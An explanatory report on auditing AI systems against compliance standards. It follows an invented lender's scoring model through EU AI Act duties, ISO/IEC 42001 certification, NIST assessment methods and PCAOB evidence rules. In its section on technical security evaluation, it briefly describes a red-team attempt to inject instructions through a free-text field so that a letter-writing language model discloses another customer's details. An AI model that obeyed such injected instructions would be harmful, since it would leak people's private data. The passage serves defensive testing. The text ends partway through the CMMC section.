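# Auditing AI systems against compliance standards: what counts as sufficient evidence of explainability, traceability and robustness

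## What an auditor must decide about an AI system

An AI compliance audit examines whether an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, meets a stated requirement. The requirement may come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the organisation's own policy. Auditors call the organisation under examination the auditee. Auditing is much older than AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit in any field as a systematic and independent evaluation based on evidence, and notes that finance, health and education accept audits as proof of good management. AI systems are harder to audit because much of their behaviour comes from training data, so an auditor cannot just read the rules a system follows and compare them with the rules it ought to follow.

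An invented lender that offers personal loans online illustrates the problem. An applicant enters income, rent, debts and employment, and the lender adds a payment history from a credit bureau. A scoring model, which the lender trained on its own past loans, uses these entries to estimate the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The software declines applications with estimates above a fixed cut-off, sends those in a narrow band just below it to a human reviewer, and approves the rest. For each refusal, a second program identifies the entries that raised the estimate most, and a language model rented from an outside supplier turns that list into a letter giving reasons. The reviewers read a sample of these letters before they go out, and they reconsider a refusal when an applicant complains.

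The refused applicant sees only the letter and has to use it to judge whether the lender made a mistake, whether a complaint is worthwhile and what to change before applying again.

### How an audit differs from a test

Suppose the lender's engineers take 10,000 applications from the first half of 2026, raise or lower the declared income on each by up to 2%, and run them through the scoring model again. The decision stays the same in 9,930 cases. The result of this test is an observation that 99.3% of these decisions did not change when the incomes were changed this way.

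An auditor who receives the figure must still find out whether the engineers tested the version that handles applications today, whether the 10,000 applications resemble the ones now coming in, and whether the engineers ran other tests and left out the results. The auditor must also establish whether 99.3% is good enough and who decides that. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between testing and auditing. Tests produce observations about behaviour under particular conditions, while an auditor has to judge whether the collected evidence is adequate for the stated objective and make the limits of that judgement explicit.

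The judgement needs a claim, a criterion and a scope, all fixed in advance. The claim is a specific statement about the system that the audit will test. The criterion is the requirement or threshold against which the auditor judges the claim. The scope sets out which components, uses and period the audit covers, and what it leaves out.

Audit evidence is all the information on which the auditor bases a conclusion, whether it supports or contradicts the claim being audited. It can include logs, monitoring data, design documents and interviews as well as test results. Auditors judge whether there is enough evidence, given the risk (sufficiency), and whether it is reliable and relevant to the claim (appropriateness). Another 10,000 runs on a version that the lender retired last year would add more evidence without making it any more appropriate.

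An auditor's conclusion can depend on the criteria used. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's assurance standard for accountants who examine things other than past financial accounts, gives the example of customer satisfaction. One evaluator might count the complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, another might count repeat purchases over three months, and the two could reach different results about the same company. The board warns that without suitable criteria, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. AI auditing has few settled criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on audits of the leading AI companies, finds no set of criteria for the most advanced systems that is universally accepted, nor one detailed enough to use. For the lender, this means that somebody has to choose the figure, whether 99% or another,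 and defend the choice.

An audit whose scope is too narrow can miss a fault without anyone noticing. For example, the scoring model may work as designed and the second program may correctly list high debt as the main reason for a refusal, but the language model may write that the applicant's income was too low. Neither a test of the scoring model nor a check of the letter's grammar and tone would find this fault, because it lies in the handover from the second program to the language model. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of 58 documents on auditing whole AI systems, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) borrow the rule from aerospace that system-level faults call for system-level tests. AI practice falls short of this rule. In a count they cite, more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

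### The four properties

Explainability is how well someone can account for a system's outputs to the people who must understand or contest them. In the lender's case, the auditor must decide whether the letter gives a refused applicant the real reasons in a usable form.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how an output came about, and which data, model version and people were involved. If an applicant complains in November about a refusal in March, the lender must be able to find the entries, the score, the version of each model, the draft letter and the name of any reviewer who worked on the case.

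Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving within specified acceptable limits when its inputs or operating conditions change. The changes may be accidental, such as a typing error or a recession that alters who applies for loans, or they may be deliberate attempts to fool the system.

Accountability means that identifiable people have both the duty and the power to answer for the system and correct it. A manager who is named in the policy but cannot switch off the scoring model has the duty but lacks the power.

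A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. The lender might keep perfect records of every refusal and still be unable to explain why the model weighed the entries as it did. Or it might send clear and accurate letters but have no record, six months later, of which model version produced the score. A model can also be robust and still produce consistently wrong results.

Writers often confuse auditability with transparency and explainability, but Verma and colleagues separate the three. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. Explainability means making these processes understandable to humans. Auditability is the capacity of a system, including the processes around it, to be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable.

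The lender could publish a long account of its scoring method and write excellent letters, yet delete its logs after thirty days. It would be fairly transparent and explainable, but an auditor could not check what happened to last spring's applicants. Conversely, an auditor can reach a conclusion on many claims about a secret and very complicated model if its owner keeps full records and allows tests, even though the public learns little about it. Auditability is not fully separate from explainability, since Verma and colleagues also count the opacity of complex models among the main technical obstacles to auditing them. An auditor who cannot find out why a model behaves as it does has to rely more on records and on tests of its outputs.

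### Turning "the model is robust" into a claim

An auditor cannot confirm or refute the claim that "the model is robust", because it leaves open which model, robust in what respect, against what, and to what degree. Owotogbe and colleagues ask for the object of the assessment, the behaviour and its acceptance criterion, and the condition under which the behaviour must hold. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images carry random noise of a stated severity. Blur, fog and changes of lighting would each need a separate test, because evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness under another.

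For the lender, an auditable version might read:

> Version 4.2 of the scoring model, with the cut-off in force since 1 March 2026, gives the same decision on at least 99% of the applications received in the first half of 2026 when declared monthly income changes by up to 2% in either direction and every other entry stays the same.

The system is version 4.2 with a particular cut-off, the behaviour is an unchanged decision, the condition is a small change in declared income, and the threshold is 99%. With these specified, the engineers' result of 9,930 out of 10,000 is relevant to a specific claim, and an auditor can see how the test could fall short. If the engineers tried only changes of plus 2% and minus 2%, the two ends of the range, they learned nothing about the values in between, where some kinds of model can switch to a different decision and back again.

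Writing the claim out also exposes its weaknesses. A threshold of 100% would be unreasonable, because in any system with a cut-off, some applications lie so close to it that a tiny change would reverse the decision. More seriously, a model that declined every applicant would get a perfect score, because its decisions would never change. Stability is useful only if the model is also reasonably accurate, so the lender needs a second claim about accuracy.

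The claim is also narrow. It does not cover a recession, a missing credit-bureau record, applicants who lie on purpose, or the letters. These need separate claims. The letters also pose another problem, because the supplier may change the language model without the lender's knowledge. Owotogbe and colleagues presented 128 practitioners with 43 requirements for robustness audits, drawn from the research literature, and the comments led them to add only one more, which concerned this problem. An auditor should identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

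### Four exercises that go by the name of AI audit

Suppose the lender now announces that its AI "has passed an audit". This could refer to at least four different exercises, each of which supports a different claim.

**Management-system certification** examines an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which it runs some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI. An auditor from a certification body checks whether the lender has such a system and follows it. The body then certifies only that the management system, within a named scope, conforms to the standard, not that the scoring model is accurate or robust. The rules for certification bodies, as listed in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's national accreditation board, require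 the certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. They also bar the client from using the certification mark in any way that suggests a product conforms. The lender may therefore advertise a certified AI management system but not a certified scoring model. The first certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a recertification audit in the third.

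**Conformity assessment** examines a product or system against legal or technical requirements. The term also covers management-system certification, according to the abstract of the standard for bodies that do this certification (ISO/IEC, 2025). The EU's AI Act uses the term more narrowly, to mean the process of demonstrating that a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements for such systems (European Commission, *Article 3*). Credit scoring of individuals is on the Act's high-risk list, but the rules for listed uses apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

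The Portuguese government's *Certification and Conformity Assessment* explains that the provider carries out this assessment internally for most systems that are not part of an already regulated product. The provider then declares that the system conforms to the Act, and does so under its "sole responsibility", a phrase from the Act's annex, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*. The lender built its own scoring system and uses it under its own name, so it would make this declaration itself. The declaration carries legal weight because the lender takes on responsibility for compliance by making it, but it is not an independent opinion.

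In an **attestation by an accounting firm**, the accountant examines a statement, typically one made by the lender's management, such as that its controls over changes to the scoring model worked effectively from January to June. The accountant then gives a conclusion on whether the statement is free from material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to its readers. Many technology firms already buy such reports, known as SOC 2 reports, on the security and privacy of their services. *A new frontier*, an article in the American accounting profession's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, predicts similar engagements for AI, covering either an organisation's governance or a system's functionality. The difference matters to anyone relying on the report, because an opinion that the lender approves model changes properly does not cover whether the model scores people correctly.

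**Technical security evaluation** examines how well a particular version of a system resists attack. The evaluators work from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. One of them might pose as an applicant and type instructions into a free-text box to try to make the language model put another customer's details into the letter. The evaluators then report which attacks they tried and which succeeded. Under a formal scheme such as the Common Criteria, which governments use for security products, a certificate also states that a named version met specified security requirements after examination to a specified depth. Neither the report nor the certificate rules out other successful attacks.

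None of the four replaces another. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a Compact article from the accounting firm KPMG, follows a fictional lender much like this one. It concludes that the AI management standards alone cannot provide the assurance the AI Act requires, because they do not cover individual systems. KPMG sells the additional work, but the certification rules support the article on this point.

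Terminology also makes comparison harder. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for a wider examination that includes its development. Accountants use "assurance" for the confidence that an independent conclusion gives its readers. One practitioner told the Journal of Accountancy that her company avoids the word in its reports because many places regulate its use. Davis and colleagues note that work called "AI audit" often lacks the independent oversight that auditors in other industries take for granted. It is safer to ask who examined what, and against which criterion, than to rely on the name.

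### Reasonable and limited assurance

Even within one kind of audit, conclusions differ in strength. The accountants' standard has two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute confidence in the conclusion, and limited assurance is lower confidence based on less work.

The IAASB bases both levels of assurance on engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the statement under examination is materially wrong. This risk depends on how prone the lender's statement is to error, how likely the lender's own checks are to miss an error, and how likely the audit procedures are to miss it as well. The practitioner influences only the last of these. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce engagement risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, a greater risk is acceptable, so the practitioner may examine fewer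 items, rely more on questions to staff, and test fewer controls or none.

The two levels also lead to differently worded conclusions. In a reasonable-assurance report on the lender's claim about version 4.2, the practitioner would state in positive form that the claim is correct in all material respects. In a limited-assurance report, the practitioner would state that, on the basis of the procedures performed, nothing came to their attention to suggest that the claim is wrong. The second conclusion depends heavily on how hard the practitioner looked, so a limited-assurance report has to summarise the procedures. A hurried reader could still take the two conclusions to mean the same.

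Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. In the board's view, practitioners cannot ordinarily express either level as a number, so "reasonable" does not mean 95%. Reasonable assurance is never certainty, because auditors test selectively, use judgement and work mostly with evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive.

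Under the standard, a criterion that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance, so "the model is robust" is too vague for either. The level of assurance can vary between claims in the same report. For example, the lender might obtain reasonable assurance that it logged every refusal between January and June, but only limited assurance that version 4.2 keeps its decisions stable.

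## What AI laws and standards require providers to show

For a lender in the European Union, the first place to look for audit criteria is the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as the lender's, fall on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The lender is both the provider and the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system.

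### When the requirements start to apply

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators said they postponed the requirements mainly because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that will supervise the Act were late.

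An older system may be exempt from these requirements. If a high-risk system was already in service before the relevant date, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Version 4.2 of the lender's scoring model was already handling applications in 2026. If the lender doesn't change the design, it could keep using that version after December 2027 without having to provide the evidence described below. An auditor therefore needs the date of first use and the history of design changes before looking at any test result, because they determine whether the Act's requirements apply. Suppose the lender brings a redesigned system into service in 2028.

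### Documentation, logs and instructions

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes into service and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the requirements and give authorities clear and comprehensive information to check this. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

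The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum documentation, which comes closest to a list of evidence that an auditor can ask for. The provider must describe the system's purpose, version and architecture, what it optimises for, and any trade-offs made to comply. It must say where the training data came from and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned it. It must also supply the testing procedures, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Under a separate item, it must explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system.

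The lender's income test would fit here. The engineers' result would go into a signed report, with the supporting logs and an explanation of why counting unchanged decisions is a sensible measure. Annex IV does not set a minimum result.

The annex also covers pre-trained systems from third parties, which could include the rented language model that writes the letters. The lender may know very little about that model. Under the amended Act, a provider and the supplier of a component in its high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Failure to do so can lead to a fine. An auditor can ask to see this agreement, and a lender without one will have trouble documenting the letters.

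For traceability, the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

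The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that Article 12 leaves the choice of data open for every other system. The lender could log scores, error rates and changes in the mix of applicants, and reasonably argue that it had served all the listed purposes, but it might still be unable to reconstruct one refusal from March. An auditor who wants the draft letter and the reviewer's name for each case should write that into the criterion rather than assume that Article 12 covers it.

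Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers show this through the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what these must contain, including the system's purpose and limitations, foreseeable risks, the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Article 13 sets no test of comprehension, so a provider need not show that anyone who read the instructions then interpreted the output correctly.

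These instructions are for the lender's reviewers and their managers, not the refused applicant, so a good letter to the applicant does not prove compliance with Article 13. A separate provision of the Act covers the individual's right to an explanation.

### Oversight, accuracy and robustness

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. According to the law firm DLA Piper, overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, monitor it, detect anomalies, interpret its outputs, override or disregard them, and interrupt the system where necessary. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The wording Mishcon de Reya reproduces qualifies these abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate".

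Annex IV requires an assessment of the oversight measures needed, but it does not limit how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour or set a share of planted errors that a reviewer must catch. Article 14's one numerical requirement is that at least two people must generally confirm a remote biometric identification match separately before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resilient to outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's security measures must address attacks such as tampering with the training data and crafting inputs that cause a mistake. Systems that keep learning in service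 need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions.

The provider must declare the accuracy level and its metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no numerical minimum. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods, and the Commission is to encourage their development.

So the Act sets neither the lender's 99% nor any other figure. The lender chooses the pass mark, even though it is the one being audited, but its documentation must justify the metrics and describe how it manages risk. The auditor can ask what harm an unstable decision does to an applicant, why 2% is a realistic error in declared income, and why one changed decision in a hundred is tolerable. If the file gives no reasons for the choice of metric, it is incomplete under Annex IV, however good the test result.

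### Who examines the evidence

Like most providers, the lender assesses its own system through a procedure called internal control. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor.

Internal control, set out in *Annex VI*, has three steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for design, testing and monitoring, complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that the development process and the monitoring after release match the documentation. The annex does not require different people to write and examine the documentation. National authorities can examine it later, which may be the first outside scrutiny for many providers.

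The Commission can require outside assessment for further uses, including credit scoring. In doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough assessors.

Those assessors are notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate to carry out conformity assessments. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, they assess the provider's quality management system and examine the technical documentation for the particular AI system. They get full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for their task. They can demand more evidence or more tests, and must carry out adequate tests themselves if the provider's tests do not satisfy them.

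The notified body may inspect the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, it has made a reasoned request, and every other reasonable means of verifying conformity has proved insufficient. These limits protect trade secrets, but they also mean that a certificate can be based largely on documents, data and the provider's own test reports.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the conclusions of the assessment and any conditions. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If it failed because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system and may retest the AI system during those audits.

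A provider of a biometric system can choose between assessing itself and using a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications. If it has applied neither, it must use a notified body. The lender assesses itself even when there are no standards and it has only the word "appropriate" to assess against.

AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. Some of these laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may skip it only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

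### What a harmonised standard would change

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, publishes a reference to it, providers that follow the standard have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that their systems meet the legal requirements it covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

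A standard that creates a presumption of conformity would help an auditor considerably, because they could check whether the lender did what the standard prescribes rather than judge whether its system's robustness is "appropriate". If a future standard specified how to vary a scoring model's inputs and how to justify the limits, the auditor would no longer need to defend their own method. They would still have to check that the Official Journal cites that edition, that the citation carries no restriction, and that the lender applied the whole standard to the version of the model now in service. A standard on logging would create no presumption about accuracy. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not apply them must describe in detail how it met the requirements.

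The AI Act standards were not available when the Omnibus became law. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a legal blog's account of the new timetable, describes them as still to come in July 2026. The listing for *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, one of the European standards organisations, shows that the draft standard on logging went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication forecast for 30 May 2027. That is about six months before the requirements reach credit scoring. The same draft cites the quality management standard, EN 18286, as an unpublished final draft. Even after a standard is published, the presumption of conformity begins only when its reference appears in the Official Journal.

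Until then, a provider that advertises conformity with a draft gives useful evidence of its method but gains no legal presumption of conformity. Codes of practice under the Act do not create one either. However, a high-risk system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it fulfils the conditions in that law.

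### Certified management systems and voluntary frameworks

Because the European standards are late, a lender may well offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. The standard, published in 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its AI systems' risks and effects on people, control its documents, monitor results, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. The scope printed on the certificate may be the whole company or one department.

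ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The rules cover, among other things, what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. They make it more likely that a competent person has examined the management system.

Suppose the lender requires its engineers to run the income test and its head of risk to sign the report before any scoring model goes live. The certification auditor picks several releases, finds a signed report for each, and concludes that the lender follows its procedure, without needing to run the test again. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set the 99% pass mark either. The lender could have earned the same certificate with a pass mark of 90% if it had accepted that figure in its risk assessment. The next model might also go live a week after the audit, in which case the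 auditor won't have checked its report.

The certificate still gives an auditor some reason to believe that the lender's test reports belong to the versions they name and that somebody with authority read them. It therefore helps the auditor judge the reliability of other evidence, but it is only indirect evidence of whether the model is robust.

The European quality management standard is meant to follow the law more closely. In *prEN 18286*, a 2025 draft from the Greek standards body ELOT, "quality" can mean compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers, and the management system can relate directly to particular AI systems. An auditor could then trace a requirement from the procedure to the system. But quality management and robustness are separate obligations under the Act, so evidence of a well-run quality system is not enough to show that an AI system is robust.

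The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable and document the limits of that finding. The required level of validity and reliability depends on the organisation's own tolerance for risk, which the framework deliberately does not prescribe. A lender that says only that it "aligns with NIST" has therefore given an auditor little to test. An auditor can use the framework as a criterion once the lender writes down which outcomes it has adopted, for which system, and what result would count as failure.

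### Turning the obligations into checks

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing detail in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They found that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework offer only partial foundations for verifying compliance with the Act. They grouped the Act's obligations under eleven headings: seven from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They then divided these into 48 narrower requirements and attached 66 verification activities, drawing on international standards, an auditors' manual and data protection law, and on research papers where those sources had gaps.

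Each activity is either a control, which checks procedures, documents or safeguards, or a test of how the system behaves. Each targets the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. For Article 15, the mapping includes stress tests, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, fault injection, simulated attacks, and a check that the model's stated confidence matches its performance. This is more useful to an auditor than the words "appropriate level of robustness" alone.

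The classification also shows that evidence about human oversight is likely to be limited. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, whereas five of the seven for robustness are tests. An auditor following the mapping would confirm that the lender's reviewers can override the scoring model and that the logs record each override, but none of the listed activities would show whether the reviewers notice a wrong score.

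Even the activities labelled as tests often check only whether a test took place. The activity for simulated attacks is to examine "whether adversarial testing is conducted", and the one for stress tests is similar. The lender could satisfy both with a report showing that the system did badly. Some activities also go beyond the article they belong to. Under human oversight, for example, the mapping includes checks that users can adjust the system to their preferences, although Article 14 is about the people who supervise it. Buscemi and colleagues expect others to adapt their breakdown and do not present it as a definitive reading of the law, so an auditor would be misusing it as a fixed checklist.

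They tried the mapping on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. Some entries in the resulting table describe completed work, such as trials with synthetic attacks and with heavy simulated traffic. Others are instructions for future work, such as providing the detection rate and making sure that a simpler fallback exists. The case shows that the mapping can organise an evidence file for a real system. But it does not compare the detector's performance with any threshold, so it does not test how to judge compliance from a complete file.

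The *Article 15* checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS separates questions with a yes-or-no answer from those that need an assessment in context. The yes-or-no questions include whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. Those that need an assessment in context include whether the tests were thorough and covered all relevant scenarios, and whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use.

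European standards bodies are also working on guidance for assessors. According to the German electrotechnical association VDE, a planned standard, prEN 18285, is meant to set out the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. A notified body would then know to expect a robustness report, for example. Someone would still have to decide whether a report that tested small errors in declared income, but not a recession, is enough for a lender.

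## How security audits judge whether evidence is enough

Financial auditors have long had to decide when they have enough evidence, and they have written rules for doing so. In the United States, the main rule on evidence in audits of listed companies is *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that carry out these audits. Security schemes use similar ideas, and an AI auditor can apply the same reasoning, although AS 1105 concerns company accounts and is not binding on audits of scoring models.

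### More evidence and better evidence

Under AS 1105, an auditor needs more evidence as the risk of a material error rises, and less corroboration as the quality of the evidence improves. But an auditor cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind.

Suppose the lender wants to show that its letters give the real reasons for each refusal. It gives the auditor 500 letters that its reviewers have marked as correct. The reviewers saw only the letters, not the second program's lists of reasons, so their marks show only that the letters sounded plausible. Another 5,000 letters marked the same way would not fix this. The auditor would learn more by comparing 20 letters with the corresponding lists.

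How relevant evidence is depends on when the auditor carries out a procedure, how detailed the information is, and which kind of error the procedure can detect. An auditor who takes refusals from the lender's decision log and looks for the matching letters can find refusals without a letter, but not refusals that never reached the log. To find those, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the email system's list of sent letters, and look for each letter's refusal in the log. Financial auditors face the same choice when they decide whether to test for overstated or understated figures.

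Under the PCAOB's general rules, evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. Information that the company produced is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it. A screenshot of the lender's monitoring dashboard, attached to an email, is weak by most of these criteria. A query that the auditor runs on the log database is better, although the lender still produced the log.

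AI auditors will often have to work with material that the auditee produced. The PCAOB allows this, but requires the auditor to test either the material's accuracy and completeness or the controls over them, and to consider whether the material is precise enough for the purpose. In the income test, the auditor would check how the engineers extracted the 10,000 applications, and whether any were lost during extraction, before relying on the 9,930 unchanged decisions.

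Auditors need to take similar care with outside information that the company passes on. The payment histories in the lender's database came from the credit bureau, but the lender has handled them since, so the auditor must find out how it received and processed them. The auditor must then test either whether the lender changed them or whether its controls over this handling work.

### Asking, watching and repeating

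Under PCAOB standards, interviewing a company's staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. Staff may describe the procedure as it appears in the manual, or may not know how often their colleagues skip it.

If the lender's head of risk says that a reviewer checks every application in the band just below the cut-off, the auditor can gather more evidence in several ways. Watching the reviewers shows only what they do during that session, and people may take more care when an auditor is in the room. Inspecting the case records shows whether a reviewer signed off each application. The auditor can also repeat the review independently on some of the same applications, which the PCAOB calls reperformance. Finally, the auditor can seek written confirmation directly from an outsider. For example, the supplier of the language model could confirm which version it was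 running in March.

Suppose the supplier replies that it replaced the model on 9 March, but the lender's log shows the same version all month. AS 1105 requires the auditor to do whatever further work will resolve the inconsistency, rather than simply prefer one source. The auditor must also consider what the inconsistency means for the rest of the audit, because if the log missed this change, it may have missed others.

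An appendix to AS 1105 covers specialists whom the company employs or hires. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence about their work if the conclusion depends heavily on it, or if the company can easily influence them. The appendix excludes specialists in information technology, so it might not apply to the lender's engineers even in a financial audit. But the reasoning fits them well, because they tested a model they had built, for an employer that wants to use it.

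### Choosing which records to examine

An auditor can examine every item, select particular items, or draw a sample. Examining everything makes sense when there are only a few large items, when the risk is significant and the other approaches don't give enough evidence, or when software can do the work. The last should be common with AI systems, since their records are digital. If the lender refused 4,000 applications between January and June, a short script can check every record for a missing score, model version or letter. Judging whether a letter gives the right reason in words an applicant can follow is harder to automate, and if a person has to read the letters, the auditor must choose which ones.

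The auditor might pick the refusals that led to complaints, or the ones closest to the cut-off. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but the PCAOB does not count it as sampling, and auditors may not project the results to the whole population. If 6 of 30 letters behind complaints give the wrong reason, the auditor can't conclude that 20% of all letters do, because applicants who receive a wrong letter may be more likely to complain. Finding 30 correct letters wouldn't show that the other 3,970 are correct either. The problem is worse if the lender chooses the letters. But a single wrong letter disproves a claim that every letter is right, however the auditor finds it.

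### Examine, interview and test

For security, the US government's main assessment manual is NIST's SP 800-53A, whose fifth revision NIST (2022) published in January 2022. It covers security and privacy controls, meaning the safeguards that protect a system and the information in it. Assessors have three methods:

- **Examine:** read documents, inspect mechanisms such as access settings, or watch an activity.
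- **Interview:** discuss the control with the people who run it or depend on it.
- **Test:** operate a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

For each method the assessor also chooses a depth, which is how rigorously to look, and a coverage, which is how widely. Both have the same three settings. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* was written for older editions of the manual, but NIST still offers it as a model. It describes the settings roughly as follows:

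| Setting | Depth when reading a document | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Look for the required content and any obvious errors or gaps | A representative sample |
| Focused | Study the document more closely for stronger evidence of the same things | The basic sample plus particular items that matter for the objective |
| Comprehensive | Analyse in detail whether the document is correct, complete and consistent | A "sufficiently large" sample, with more items again |

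The lender's auditor could, for example, analyse one release procedure in detail or skim the reports from forty releases. Stating in the plan how closely the auditor will examine the evidence, and how much of it, helps later readers see how thorough the audit was.

However, the settings come without numbers, and "sufficiently large" doesn't define how much is enough. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), NIST's companion guide for systems outside the government, sets no expected number of methods or items. The organisation chooses the depth and coverage based on how much assurance it wants.

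Focused coverage also combines a representative sample with hand-picked items. By the PCAOB's reasoning, an assessor should keep the two sets of results separate, because the hand-picked items cannot be used to make an estimate for the whole population. Even the representative sample may not support such an estimate if the assessor chose it by judgment rather than at random.

The more useful part of the method for AI is how it breaks requirements down. The 2018 edition of the companion guide, NIST's *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, splits a requirement to control where sensitive information flows into five statements for the assessor to check. Four concern whether the organisation has defined or identified something, such as its policies or the permitted destinations. Only the fifth concerns whether the organisation enforces its rules. Documents may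 be enough evidence for the first four, but not for the fifth.

The auditor could similarly break down a rule that only the lender's head of risk may change the scoring cut-off. The auditor would check that a policy names the person, that the software blocks everyone else, and that each change in the period has an approval on file. To test the block, the auditor could log in with a junior analyst's account and try to change the cut-off in a copy of the system.

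NIST's assessors record each statement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second result can mean that they found a fault or that they could not get enough information to decide. This rule is sensible because an organisation could otherwise benefit from withholding its records. But the report should state which of the two happened, because a lender whose logs record unapproved changes has a different problem from one that kept no logs.

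### What counts as evidence in CMMC

The US defence department uses NIST's method in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has consequences for contractors that fail. CMMC covers contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. The department announced it in 2019 to rely less on contractors' own statements about their security. The rule that set up the programme requires contractors at Level 2 to meet 110 security requirements (Department of Defense, 2024). Some may assess themselves, while others must hire an accredited assessment firm. A second rule, which put CMMC into defence contracts, took effect on 10 November 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025).

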